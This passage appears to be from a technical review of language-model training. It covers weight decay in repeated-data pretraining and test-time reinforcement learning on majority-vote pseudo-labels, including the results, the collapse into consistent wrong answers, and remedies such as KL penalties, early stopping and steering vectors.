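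In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) disputes that very strong weight decay is generally needed. She trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens and tuned the batch size (the number of text sequences per training step) along with the other settings. The largest model's loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. With batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 was best from the first pass over the data to the last useful one. Tuning weight decay mattered more with larger batches or less text.

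Kim and colleagues also used batches of 64, so batch size alone does not explain why their best values were so much higher. Their largest model had about a fifth as many tokens per parameter. They also repeated the text in the same order on every pass, whereas Min reshuffled it, and reshuffling alone lowered the loss from 3.011 to 2.977. Small batches make the gradient noisier, and Min suggests that this noise regularises the model. If so, noise and weight decay can partly replace each other, which supports the view that weight decay works through the training process. Weight decay is still a regulariser in the practical sense, because these models overfit without enough of it. No model in these experiments had more than a few billion parameters.

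### Training on majority answers

After pretraining, a language model can also learn from questions without answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, used this procedure:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question, with some randomness.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
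4. Training on 32 of the answers makes rewarded ones more likely, and the updated model repeats the process.

The pseudo-label is a hard label, so training on it changes the model, whereas training on the model's own probabilities would not. If 40% of the answers agree and the rest are scattered, training increases that 40% share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

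Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the test questions, without their answers, but also improved on other mathematics sets. On MATH-500 it scored almost as high as a model trained with the true answers.

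Part of the gain probably didn't come from better reasoning. Before training, a smaller model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71% of those problems. It may have learned largely to finish and state its answer.

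Zuo and colleagues also found that training could work when most pseudo-labels were wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers were so varied that most didn't match even a wrong label, so they correctly received no reward. The 92% makes the rewards look more reliable than they were, though, because when the label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too.

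More votes help only if the correct answer is already the most likely one. In that case, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) show in *Label-Free Steering* that the chance of a wrong label has a bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. If a wrong answer leads, more votes make the wrong label more certain. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors caused by too few votes from errors caused by a wrong answer leading, and point out that the latter generally cannot be detected without outside labels. Their method, which makes more cautious updates where the vote is unreliable, matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 settings.

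### Collapse and ways to limit it

Longer training can destroy the gains. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that, after 846 steps on science questions, answered 0 to unrelated problems. Its working for one contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. A classifier that puts every unlabelled image in one class fails in the same way.

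More questions can make collapse more likely, although more unlabelled data usually reduces random error. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training succeeds at first and then collapses, and that small training sets prevent the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to coupling between questions, where an update that favours an answer to one question can also favour that answer to others. It also identifies a protective kind of coupling, under which adding questions may no longer cause collapse. The gains on small test sets are therefore weak evidence about training on large collections.

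*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* proposes early stopping, the simplest remedy, and a curriculum that controls which problems the model trains on. As in weak-to-strong training, finding the best time to stop requires some true labels, because the reward keeps rising as the model collapses.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much the majority vote can change the model's answer probabilities. Suppose the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If the majority answer stays the same, the best solution multiplies that answer's original odds by e^(1/β). A majority answer that starts at 40% probability ends at 64% with β = 1 and at 99.99% with β = 0.1.

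The same formula shows when a collapsed model can stay collapsed. Suppose the answer 0 had a probability of 0.1% at the start but has since become the majority answer. With β = 0.1, the best solution gives it a probability of 96%, so it remains the majority. With β = 1, that probability is under 0.3%, so the collapse cannot last. A penalty strong enough to rule out collapse therefore also limits improvement, and it never turns a wrong majority into a right one. This calculation treats each question separately and assumes that training finds the best solution. Zuo and colleagues' stated objective has no such penalty, and their main experiments do not test one.

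Other safeguards change which answers or tokens are used to train the model. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and trains the model away from unlikely answers. It describes an earlier method that updates the model only at tokens where the model was uncertain how to continue. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

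Vakada and colleagues restricted the update by freezing the model and training only about 100,000 added parameters, one constant vector per layer, with the same majority-vote reward. In the comparison below, LoRA, the small trainable addition also used with image networks, had the same number of parameters. Scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Before training | Majority vote, no training | LoRA | Added vectors | All weights |
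|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 45.9 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, diagrams | 73.6 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual logic | 37.5 | 40.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual mathematics | 61.6 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 62.6 |

Training all the weights was best in four of the five rows, but training the added vectors achieved most of the gain. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 4,500 other mathematics problems from 46.3% to 70.9%, so the model had not just memorised its answers to the training questions. LoRA did worse with as many parameters, so it matters which parameters are trained, as well as how many. Every run with the added vectors lasted only 200 steps, so it is unclear whether such a small update would prevent the collapse seen in longer training.
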